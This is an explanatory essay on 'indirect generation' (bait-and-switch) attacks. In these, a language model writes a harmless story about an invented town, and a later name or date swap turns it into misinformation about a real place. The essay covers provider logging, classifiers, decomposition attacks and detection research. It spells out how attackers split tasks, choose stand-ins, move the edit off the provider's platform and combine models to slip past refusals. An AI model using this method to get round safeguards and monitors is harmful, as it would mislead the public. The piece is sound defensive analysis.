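# Indirect generation attacks: writing a harmless invented story with a language model, then editing in misleading claims

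## What should a reader know first about language models, safety checks and false stories?

An indirect generation attack uses a language model to produce a false story in two steps. In the generation step, someone asks the model for a harmless text about an invented or stand-in subject. In the editing step, the same model, another model, a script or a person alters that text so that it misleads readers about something real.

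Suppose a language model writes a news item saying that the public library in Marrowby, an invented town, will close on Thursdays. Someone then replaces "Marrowby" with the name of a real town whose library still opens on Thursdays. The item is now false, and a few people in the real town will stay at home because of it. The model wrote everything except the town's name, and it never wrote anything untrue about the real town.

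Whether anyone can catch this depends mostly on who gets to read which piece of text, and when.

### What reaches the model, and what the provider keeps

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word.) Software picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training. They then train it to give responses that people rate as good, and add most of the safety constraints at this second stage, called post-training.

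A language model responds only to the text in its input. A chat product may add search results or the developer's standing instructions to what the user typed, but the input doesn't include the user's plans for the answer unless the user writes them down.

The model also carries nothing over from one request to the next. Developer documentation from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each text request as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because software resends the earlier turns with each new message, or has the provider store and attach them. The context window, the maximum number of tokens in a single request, limits how much of the conversation can be included.

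The terms "conversation", "session" and "account" will come up often. A conversation is a series of messages between a user and a chatbot. A session is one stretch of use, such as a browser visit or a single run of a script. A conversation can outlast a session; for example, OpenAI's tools let developers continue one across sessions and devices. An account is a set of login credentials. One person may have several accounts, as Chatterji and colleagues point out, and a company that builds an app on somebody else's model may serve thousands of people through one account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets such customers decide whether to pass on an ID for each user.

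A provider can in principle read everything that crosses its servers, under all of its accounts. What it keeps is a matter of policy and contract. By default OpenAI holds abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the outputs of its safety classifiers. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after it has processed a request. For them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually, though the company was by then testing a replacement that looks across related ones. Anthropic went the other way for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a compulsory 30-day retention period, in force since June 2026, on the ground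 that some attacks show up only across many requests. (The examples there are repeated jailbreak attempts, espionage and data extortion. False news isn't among them.)

None of these logs records what happens to a text after it leaves the provider's system. If someone edits the text in a word processor, or with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision), the provider's records contain only the Marrowby notice.

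### The layers of protection

Developers rely on several safety checks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with those models, lists training, real-time monitors, access controls and enforcement after the fact as layers of protection against misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for misuse in general, including influence operations.

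Refusal training changes the model itself. During post-training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and the resulting tendency to refuse depends on what is in the context window. With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the emphasis somewhat by introducing safe-completions, an approach that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on a yes-or-no judgement about the user's intent. This makes sense for a biology question that has a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. It doesn't help with the Marrowby notice, because the output there is safe by any standard.

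Moderation classifiers are separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how they work. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output-only classifier reads the answer without the prompt. The paper's "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and then the answer as the model produces it, with the conversation so far as context. Anthropic had been using the first two together, but attackers had found ways to get answers that looked innocent to a classifier that could not read the prompt.

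To compare the designs, testers tried to extract answers to eight weapons questions, and an attack counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. They found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was a little under half the older pair's, but the ratio is uncertain because only two attacks on the exchange classifier were found.

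Reading more text takes more compute, so a later version used a small classifier to screen all the traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to a larger one. The final system replaced the small classifier with a low-compute probe of the model's own internal activity, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in two thousand. Developers care about that number because a safety system can refuse legitimate requests, which are called false blocks. All of these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't measure how much misinformation a filter would catch.

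A per-request check bases a safety decision on one request and its answer, without earlier or later ones. Conversation-level monitoring judges all the turns of one conversation together, so an exchange classifier that also receives the earlier turns is already doing some of it. This monitoring starts over with each new conversation.

Account-level monitoring, in which human investigators examine the activity of one account or a linked group of users, draws on more material than the other safety checks and leads to action later. Anthropic's staff cannot read all the traffic, so software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic says this helps it find behaviour that "might appear violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations. Investigators also compare an account's activity with normal patterns,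 check it against outside reports, and watch social media and hacker forums. Anthropic may then warn the user or remove the account.

Another option is output-level monitoring, which checks the text itself, either when the model returns it, as the output-only classifier does, or after someone has published it. Only a reader of the published version is certain to see the word "Tarnwick".

### False stories and merely invented ones

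*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent". Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads in order to deceive. Language models can be involved in both. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) distinguishes unintentional misinformation, where a model invents a fact and the user believes it, from intentional misinformation, where a user instructs the model to write something false.

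The library notice is neither misinformation nor disinformation when the model writes it, because nobody lives in Marrowby and so nobody is misled. It becomes misinformation when an editor changes one word and turns it into a false claim about a real town, or disinformation if the editor means to deceive. A neighbour who then forwards it in good faith spreads a false claim without lying.

Developers can't simply have their models refuse to make things up, because invented text has many legitimate uses. Novelists invent stories, satirists invent them about real people, and teachers write imaginary news items for pupils to critique. Safety researchers need invented text too. *Beyond Belief*, a 2026 study of how easily language models fall for misinformation, tests models on false notices, each paired with a harmless genuine one. The researchers generated some of the notices and built others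 from real material, including 104 claims from a fact-checking archive and 100 scam text messages. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the notices, in some cases to make a real scam more convincing while keeping every claim in it. That last request would look terrible out of context, but it was part of a defensive experiment.

The editing step looks ordinary too. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Writing accounted for 24% of use in July 2025, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user supplied, such as edits, translations and summaries. That makes roughly one message in six a request to rework existing text, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same period. Fiction has its own category within writing, and tutoring or teaching makes up another 10% of all messages. A safety system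 that treated either an invented town or a request to change a name as suspicious would mostly interrupt ordinary work.

### Jailbreaks, decomposition and indirect generation

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The forbidden material appears in the model's output, so a good enough reader could in principle recognise it there.

Some jailbreaks look similar to indirect generation. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to discuss dangerous chemicals under innocuous names. This also involves a substitution, but the model's answer still contains the dangerous instructions, and anyone who knows what the names stand for can recover them. The Marrowby notice has no disguised content, and a reader can learn from it only that an imaginary library shuts on Thursdays.

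A decomposition attack divides a harmful task into subtasks that each look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, builds such attacks systematically. Its researchers treat a harmful instruction as a neutral capability, such as sending a message, combined with particular values, such as the recipient and the content. They split each of their 253 tasks so that no subtask contained both, which produced six subtasks per task on average, with a range of three to nine. To check that each subtask looked harmless, they showed it to three guard models without the other subtasks or the original task.

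*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) puts the same contrast into symbols. Let $h$ be some harmful intent and let $c_1, \dots, c_t$ be the contents of the messages so far. There is direct harm if a single message realises $h$ by itself. In a decomposition attack no message does, but some set $I$ of them does so jointly:

$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

A monitor has to detect this in time without a list of the possible $h$, since nobody can write down every harmful intent in advance.

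An indirect generation attack is a decomposition attack whose last part is an edit. The formula applies when the same model makes the edit in the same conversation, because the $c_i$ then include both the notice and the instruction to change the name. If the edit happens elsewhere, the formula fails because the provider's messages don't include the step that completes the harm, and no set $I$ of them adds up to a false claim about Tarnwick. General results on decomposition attacks therefore apply best when the provider handles both steps.

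### A note on names

This attack has no standard terminology. In *Large Language Models are Vulnerable to Bait-and-Switch Attacks for Generating Harmful Content*, Bianchi and Zou (2024) call it "bait-and-switch" and call the stand-in subject a "proxy concept". Wei and colleagues sort attacks on the content of misinformation into four groups (straightforward generation, tailoring to an audience, rewriting to evade detection, and attacks on applications such as news recommenders), but none of these groups is defined by generating a harmless text and editing it later.

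*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar term, "editing attack", for tampering with what a model will state as fact. The paper represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The attack swaps the object, so a model that used to answer "Sundays" when asked about the library's closing day now answers "Thursdays". Two of the paper's three methods change the model's parameters, and the third puts the false fact into the prompt. Everyone who asks the altered model then gets the planted answer. In an indirect generation attack, the model stays as its developer released it, and the attacker edits a document.

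In security research, "indirect attack" usually means hiding instructions in a web page or document that a model will later process. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) uses the term this way. The user is typically the victim of such an attack, but in indirect generation the user is the attacker.

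## How is the task split, and where does the false claim go in?

Tarnwick is about to open a footbridge. (Tarnwick is as invented as Marrowby, but it plays the real town in what follows.) The bridge crosses the river Wend and opens on 3 May. Somebody who would like people to turn up a week late asks a language model for a short local news story about a footbridge in Marrowby, and the model returns this:

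> Marrowby's new footbridge over the Orrin will open on 3 May, two years after the old one closed. "I've been walking the long way round to the bakery since then," said Ada Finch, 71, who plans to be first across.

In the editing step, the same person changes "Marrowby" to "Tarnwick" and "3 May" to "10 May". Only two of the story's 40 words are different, but the story now gives the wrong date for a real bridge.

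Most of the work was in the other 38 words, which the model wrote. It put the news in the first sentence, as a reporter would, and kept to the tone of a local paper. It also made up a resident with a reason to care about the bridge, so the story reads as though a reporter had interviewed someone. Most people could write two sentences like these themselves, but a model saves a forger real effort on a 600-word article, or on 50 versions of it in different voices.

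The edit supplies the false link to a real subject. Developers don't train models to refuse false footbridge dates, but the task can be split the same way for a false claim about a vaccine, which a model may well refuse to write. The edit can be very short, with only two words changed in this example, and it takes so little skill that a search-and-replace command or a small open-weight model can do it.

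The forger still has to choose a stand-in that suits the target, learn enough about the target to make the story plausible, and look for details that don't belong. Here the forger missed the river's name. The story still puts the bridge over the Orrin, but anyone who lives in Tarnwick knows the river is the Wend.

### Bianchi and Zou's demonstration

Bianchi and Zou of Stanford demonstrated the attack in February 2024. Safety researchers had mostly studied models' outputs, and few had looked at what a person could turn a safe output into.

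The attack centers on a stand-in subject. A good stand-in resembles the target closely enough that the same sentences fit both, either because they are the same sort of thing or because they have been in similar situations. The model has no reason to refuse, because both the request and a faithful answer to it are harmless.

The researchers tried this on GPT-4, through the interface that OpenAI provides for other people's software, and on Claude 2, through its website. They produced medical misinformation, false political news and hostile statements about demographic groups. (The last of these is abuse more than misinformation, though the method is the same.)

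In one of the medical examples, Claude 2 declined a direct request to praise a worthless remedy and explained that no solid evidence supported it. It then answered a parallel question about a legitimate medical subject, and replacing that subject with the remedy turned the answer into a confident recommendation. The political examples range from a single paragraph about one politician to a story with several invented characters. When the attacker gives each character a real person's name, the relationships between the characters carry over, so a few replacements can produce a whole false scandal.

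Bianchi and Zou attribute much of the attack's success to instruction-following, or how closely a model follows detailed requests about style, tense and vocabulary. Forgers could always change the names in a published article, but they couldn't choose how the original was written. A model can write an article that already suits the target. For instance, if the story never names its river, the forger can't accidentally leave the name "Orrin" in the edited version.

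The paper reports that models didn't always follow the instructions and sometimes added words that a simple replacement missed. GPT-4 often used a synonym for one of the stand-ins, which left the edited text unusable without further work. Some targets lacked an obvious stand-in. One of the political examples worked only because the researchers found a historical event that connected the two figures.

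Bianchi and Zou show that the attack is possible, but they didn't measure its success rate, which is the largest gap in their work. It is therefore unclear how often the attack works or how many attempts a usable text takes. Their examples are mostly successes, and at least one is a single sentence picked from many that GPT-4 wrote. They report that GPT-4 rarely refused and that Claude 2 refused more often, including some harmless requests, but they give no counts. They think a general audience might find the results convincing, which is plausible, but they didn't test the texts on readers.

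Both models are also about three years old. Bianchi and Zou expected leftover words to become less of a problem for attackers as models got better at following instructions. Models have since become much better at that, so the first of the two practical limits has probably weakened. The second limit depends more on the target than on the model.

They also expected attackers to automate the whole process, although their examples are individual demonstrations. They favour watermarks and automated fact-checking as remedies, both of which apply once the text is in circulation.

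### Where the edit happens

Whoever has the Marrowby story can make the edit in any of four places. The published story is the same each time, but the records left behind differ. In the table, the "first provider" is the company whose model wrote the story, and it keeps ordinary logs.

| Where the edit happens | What the first provider receives | What its records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same conversation | The Marrowby story, then a request to change the town and the date | The real opening date, and the user's purpose |
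| In a new conversation on the same account | The story in one conversation; the pasted story and the request in another | Any explicit link between the two conversations, as well as the date and purpose |
| With another account or provider | The Marrowby story. If the second account is with the same company, also the request, under a different login | The request itself, or else the fact that one person holds both accounts |
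| In an open-weight model, a script or a text editor | The Marrowby story | The edit and everything after it |

The provider has the most information when the edit is made in the same conversation. The software resends the earlier turns, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange gets both the story and the request to change the town. The classifier still lacks the fact that makes the result false. A council clerk adapting a neighbouring town's press release would ask for the same two changes, and for the clerk 10 May would be the right date.

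"The same conversation" is also a looser idea than it sounds. For developers who build on Claude, a conversation is whatever list of messages their software sends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* points out that the earlier turns attributed to Claude needn't have come from Claude at all, since developers may write them themselves. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but each thread expires five minutes after its last request, and deletion follows within an hour of its last use. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the conversations that developers store with it until somebody deletes them. (These are rules for running a chat, and a company may keep separate logs for abuse monitoring.)

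If the user starts a new conversation for the edit, they must paste the story in, so that conversation contains both the complete Marrowby story and the request to move it to Tarnwick. It leaves out only that the same model wrote the story as fiction an hour earlier. A provider that compared the two conversations would find the same 40 words in both, and by default OpenAI has up to 30 days to do this.

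Under zero data retention, only Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's newer system that looks across related interactions, could make the comparison. The content it reads stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system as an option. If it flagged the footbridge story, OpenAI's staff would receive the category and severity of the alert but neither version of the text, and would have to rely on the customer to share both versions.

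If the attacker uses a second provider for the edit, each company sees only half of the task. The first sees an innocent story about Marrowby, and the second sees a user paste in a story and ask for a different town and date, which is a very ordinary request. Neither company can connect the halves without information from the other.

That kind of sharing does happen occasionally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. OpenAI linked the operation to an actor whose accounts it had shut down the year before, and it credits Anthropic's published report for the connection. The report also says that threat actors increasingly appeared to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title repeats that they may use different ones at different points in their work. These observations show that a single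 company's logs may cover only part of an operation, but neither shows anyone splitting a story in the way described here.

When someone edits the text outside a monitored service, the provider has to infer the edit from what appears later. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 report, a scam network wanted to get rid of long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. According to OpenAI, the network either asked ChatGPT to remove them or apparently removed them by hand before publication. A request to ChatGPT would be logged, but OpenAI could detect a deletion by hand only by comparing the model's output with what the scammers published. Similarly, the report describes hackers who mostly asked for innocuous pieces of code and probably used them elsewhere. In one of those cases, OpenAI says it couldn't independently verify any activity off its platform.

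OpenAI was still publishing case studies of its own users in February 2026, although the security writer Bruce Schneier had predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that within a year threat actors would run their models locally and "we won't have this kind of visibility". His forecast was too strong, at least as applied to all threat actors, but OpenAI's reports can't include operations that had already moved elsewhere. The editing step is the easiest part to move because it requires so little of the model.

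### Swapping a name and inserting a claim

The Tarnwick forger made two kinds of change. One was a name swap, replacing "Marrowby" with "Tarnwick", which turns every sentence in the story into a statement about Tarnwick. The river is wrong, the two-year closure is probably wrong, and Tarnwick has no Ada Finch. If all these details were true of Tarnwick, the swap would produce a true story.

Changing the date is a claim insertion. For an example with no other edits, suppose the model had written an accurate story about the Tarnwick bridge, with the right river and a real resident, and somebody then changed 3 May to 10 May. The original text is harmless because it is true, so it needs no stand-in. The edited text contains one false statement among statements that anyone can confirm.

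Neither edit changes the text's style much. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether writing style could expose false text from language models. People tend to write differently when they are trying to deceive, but the models' style stayed the same whatever the user's motive. Style could help identify machine-written text, whether the model had completed a text or helped edit one. But it couldn't separate honest uses of a model from dishonest ones in either case, so a detector has to check the facts.

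In *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022) took news articles by human writers and replaced every mention of up to three people, organisations or places. They then trained detectors to tell the altered articles from untouched ones. The test contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. Their own detector combined a language model with a database of facts about subjects that have an English Wikipedia article. It was right 66–68% of the time when one name had been replaced and 79–84% when up to three had been, because more wrong names gave it more contradictions to find.

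Even then, the detector identified fewer than 15% of the altered names. Small places are also a problem because a database may have no entry for them. The detector caught only 52–62% of articles in which a single name had been replaced with one missing from the database.

These results only partly fit the footbridge case, because Jawahar and colleagues replaced a few randomly chosen names in true articles, whereas an indirect generation attack replaces the main subject of an invented one. Replacing the main subject should leave more contradictions for a careful forger to fix, since none of the surrounding detail was written about the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, found that some entrants in a fake-news competition at Penn State revised the model's text by hand to fix such details, including fake names and unrealistic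 locations.

Researchers have studied claim insertion more often. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) made it one of four experimental settings. They gave GPT-3.5 a factual passage written by a person and had it insert a chosen false answer while changing as few details as possible. In the other three settings, the model wrote a false passage from scratch, restated the false answer in several ways, or was left to make its own mistakes. Because people wrote the original passages, the insertion setting tests the editing step without the generation step.

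Pan and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the model's passages from human ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The classifier scored 99.7% on passages written from scratch, 99.8% on restatements and 91.4% on revised passages, presumably because most of the words in the revised passages were still human. When the training examples came from a different source, the scores fell to 64.8%, 52.6% and 50.7% respectively, so unfamiliar material reduced this detector's accuracy more than revision did.

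Small edits could still do nearly as much damage as wholly invented passages. Pan and colleagues planted both kinds of false passage in the text collections that question-answering systems search. On encyclopedia questions, one system's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 42.8% with edited passages and to 42.3% with invented ones. The gap was wider on questions about COVID-19 news, where accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3% with edited passages and to 15.7% with invented ones.

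GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer work finds the same difficulty. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, generated 6,798 false news articles by several methods and asked language models to classify them. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash with a medium amount of reasoning, caught 90–92% of the articles produced by directly requesting a false story, but only 61–66% of those in which the generating model had slightly changed the facts of a claim. GPT-4o caught fewer than 2% of that second group, so detectors have improved greatly. Every article in the set was false, so these figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag true stories.

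A third group of articles in *Many Ways to Be Fake* resembles a name swap in reverse. The researchers took a true claim and had the model write it up with background from a different but related story. Gemini 3 Flash caught 63–66% of these, only slightly better than its score for small factual changes. Background from the wrong story therefore doesn't guarantee detection, even though the detector most often based its correct verdicts on incorrect names and factual inconsistencies. Articles with invented quotations or citations were easier to catch than ones with extra true facts, probably because each invented source adds another possible error.

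The footbridge would be a hard case for any of these detectors. GPT-5.1, the second-best model in the comparison, did relatively badly on local news, and the researchers suggest that training data may contain too little of it. If a model's training data never mentions Tarnwick's footbridge, the model has nothing to check the 10 May date against.

Current benchmarks cover inserting a claim better than swapping a name. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven recent models across 60 topics on two separate tasks, fabricating an article and rewriting a true one to mislead. In the rewriting task, the model itself inserts the misleading claim on request. Neither task has the model write a harmless text about one subject and someone else then replace that subject's name with another.

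*A trace in the words themselves.* Both kinds of edit can leave a mark that has nothing to do with facts, provided that the first text carried a suitable watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, designed a watermark for this purpose and tested it on replacements, insertions and deletions of one to six tokens. In the simplest version, software divides the vocabulary into two lists, A and B, and nudges the model to alternate between them. Anyone who edits the text without knowing the lists is likely to break the alternation at that point. To find the break, a detector slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text and computes, for each position $t$,

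$$E(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} I(t-i)$$

where $I(j)$ is 1 if the window starting at position $j$ fits the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. $E(t)$ is thus the share of windows containing token $t$ that fit, and a low value marks a likely edit. Xie and colleagues report that the method did well at locating edits in text from two open-weight models.

If the Marrowby story had such a watermark, a detector might flag "Tarnwick" and "10" without any information about bridges. It would be just as likely to flag the council clerk's honest correction, and it would not work if the first text came from a model without the watermark.

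## Why does a check on each request miss the combined result?

Suppose a teacher and the forger ask a model, in the same words, for a short news story about a new footbridge in Marrowby, and both get the same 40 words back. The teacher wants a passage for her pupils to punctuate. The forger will change the town to Tarnwick and the date to 10 May. A per-request check must treat them alike because it receives the same request and the same answer both times. It can't block the forger without also denying the teacher a harmless exercise, and if it allows the story, the forger has nearly everything the forgery needs.

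Some notation helps to show why a cleverer check wouldn't get out of this. Let $c(q, a)$ be the check's verdict on a request $q$ and its answer $a$, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". (The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built uses both, while simpler classifiers use only one.) The text that people eventually read is

$$t = E(a_1, \dots, a_k;\, e)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the answers the user collected, $e$ is the edit, and $E$ is whatever process puts them together. Let $w$ stand for the relevant facts, such as the day the Tarnwick bridge really opens, and let $H(t, w)$ be 1 if the text misleads people about them. The attack works when

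$$c(q_i, a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and yet} \quad H(t, w) = 1.$$

These conditions are compatible because $c$ depends on one request and its answer, while $H$ depends on the finished text and the facts. The teacher and the forger have the same $(q, a)$, but $H$ is 0 for the worksheet and 1 for the forged notice, so no function of $(q, a)$ gets both right. A randomised check doesn't help either, since it would block both with the same probability.

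*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) also defines harm on the final output. Its adversary queries several models in turn and succeeds if it produces an output $o$ for which $r(o) = 1$, where $r$ tests for maliciousness. The output alone is usually enough to show whether a program has a security hole. Whether a news story is misleading also depends on the facts, so $H$ needs the extra $w$. If the council postponed the opening to 10 May, the forged date would become correct with no change to the text.

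### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example of safe parts with an unsafe combination. A rule produces a forbidden result $f$ only when two capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are both present. Someone with only one of them can't reach $f$, but two people with one each can reach it together. In the footbridge case, $u_1$ is the Marrowby story and $u_2$ is the pair of replacements. Spera, who works for a software vendor and has a provisional patent on the methods, presents this as the first formal proof for AI capabilities, but concedes that logicians and security researchers have long known the underlying pattern.

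*Runaway Reaction* (2026), which concerns add-on skills for AI agents, contains a similar theorem. Part of the theorem is that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too, because the combination can do everything its members can do. This doesn't carry over to text, because an edit can delete things. A writer can start with a libellous draft and cut the libel, turning a harmful first answer into a harmless final text. A per-request check can therefore miss a harmful final text or flag a request that leads to a harmless one.

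*Hidden in Plain Sight* provides evidence that harmless-looking parts occur outside toy examples, although its tasks are jobs for software agents and few of them involve disinformation. The three guard models that judged its subtasks in isolation labelled about 97% of them benign. Human labels agreed with theirs on 95–99% of a sample of 150, so mistakes by the guard models don't seem to explain the result. Six of the seven agents in the benchmark refused 88–96% of the harmful tasks when they received the whole task at once, but after the split they refused at least one subtask in only 5.5–16.6% of tasks.

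A check on each request is more likely to flag a task that is split into more parts. If the check flags 3% of subtasks, and its decisions are independent, a task with six subtasks has a $1 - 0.97^6$, or 17%, chance of triggering at least one flag. Indirect generation gives the check fewer chances because it may take only two requests, or one if the forger edits the text by hand.

### Missing information and missed warnings

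A check can fail because the request contains no sign of the attack, or because the check allows the request despite a sign. These failures need different remedies, though people often treat them as the same.

A check on the Marrowby request lacks the information it needs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when attackers and ordinary users both have reason to send a request, a check on that request alone can't tell which kind of user sent it, and better classification can't fix this. More training data, a larger classifier or longer reasoning wouldn't help, because the teacher's request and the forger's are identical. The check needs another source of information, such as a history of related requests.

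Now suppose the forger pastes the story back in and asks the model to add that walking across Tarnwick's bridge cures colds. This time the request contains the misleading claim, and anyone can tell it is false without knowing anything about Tarnwick. If a check allows it, either the check failed or its designers decided that such claims weren't worth blocking. A better classifier or a stricter policy could block the request.

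The original edit, which changed 3 May to 10 May, falls somewhere between the two, because the claim is visible but the real date isn't. A check with access to the council's website might catch the error.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes a roughly similar distinction. Its definition of a decomposition attack depends only on the requests, but an attacker may also aim for "contextually harmful messages" that the monitor never flags, and whether they go unflagged depends on the monitor too. The benchmark also marks the message that finishes delivering the harmful goal and the agent's first message that commits to it. If the forger makes the edit in the same conversation, these are, respectively, the request to change the town and the model's edited story. If the forger uses a word processor instead, the conversation contains neither message.

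One reason a check might allow a claim it could have caught is that it has to work fast. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes external filters as working under tight limits on time and computing power, so they decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model behind them may reason at much greater length.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about that gap in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a kind of encryption that takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has time to open it, but the filter doesn't. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts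 from the innocent ones. The paper acknowledges that the models in its proof may behave in a contrived way.

This theorem does not explain the footbridge attack. It applies when the filter has less computing time than the model, and a filter that could run for as long as the model would solve the puzzle and find the instruction. The Marrowby request contains no instruction for a filter to find, however long it runs, and the request about colds contains one in plain English.

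Fixing the missed warnings may also send attackers back to the cases where information is missing. Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to produce programs with deliberate security holes, using 300 combinations of programming task and hole. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models nearly always refused to write the flawed program or to add the flaw to a sound one, and none of them succeeded more than 3% of the time alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, usually tried but couldn't write the program well enough, so it also succeeded only about 3% of the time. When Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program and Llama 2 70B added the flaw, the success rate was 43%, as judged by GPT-4. Claude's refusals blocked the requests that showed the harmful purpose, so the attacker in this experiment sent those requests to Llama instead. Inserting a false date is much easier than adding a security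 hole, so a forger needs even less help from the second model.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Attackers' first requests might differ slightly from innocent ones. For example, forgers might ask for oddly specific styles or tell the model to leave out place names. But the attacks are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate check would be much less useful than its accuracy suggests.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests a day for invented stories, and 100 of them are first steps of an attack. (The 100 is made up for the sake of the arithmetic.) A check flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the innocent requests. It then raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 0.9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, and the check flags a share $d$ of attacks and $f$ of innocent requests, the share of correct alarms, or precision, is

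$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Before the flag, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by $d/f$, which is 90 here, raising them to about 1 to 111.

Anthropic's weapons filters have a lower false-alarm rate than the 1% guessed here. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's first paper on the method, found that the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and the newest version flags 0.05% of traffic. The table applies those rates to the invented-story example. This favors the filter, because a request for a weapon differs from ordinary traffic far more than one invented story differs from another.

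| Attacks flagged | Innocent requests flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 899,910 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |

The last two rows apply when the two kinds of request are indistinguishable. Then $d$ must equal $f$, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a request is an attack. Only 1 alarm in 10,000 is right, the same as if the provider picked requests at random. The provider can still catch 90 of the 100 attacks, but only by blocking nine-tenths of all stories. The first row is optimistic because it assumes that forgers' requests look different on average from those of teachers and novelists.

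This is an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than the share of break-ins it detects does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a more hopeful example. If 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks while interfering with only 0.1% of harmless interactions, 47.4% of its interventions are against real attacks. But this result depends on that low false alarm rate and on attacks being ten times as common as in the footbridge calculation.

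Measurements on real detectors are less encouraging. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 87.9%, a respectable score for ranking attacks above harmless activity. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the runs. If attacks made up 0.1% of the runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right.

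The detector's precision also depended heavily on the kind of harmless activity. When 2% of runs were attacks, precision was 11.7% if the other runs were ordinary harmless ones and 3.9% if they were harmless but hard to tell from attacks. Almost any innocent request for a made-up news story would fall into the hard group.

A provider could send the flagged requests to people instead of blocking them. At a minute each, the 10,089 alarms in the table's first row would take 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If those people read only the request and the answer, they would have the same 40 words about Marrowby that the software had. A second review helps when the first was careless or hurried, but reviewers need more to read when information is missing.

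### What the impossibility arguments establish

Three works are often cited for the view that filters can't prevent misuse. They reach similar conclusions with different arguments, some of which apply to this attack better than others.

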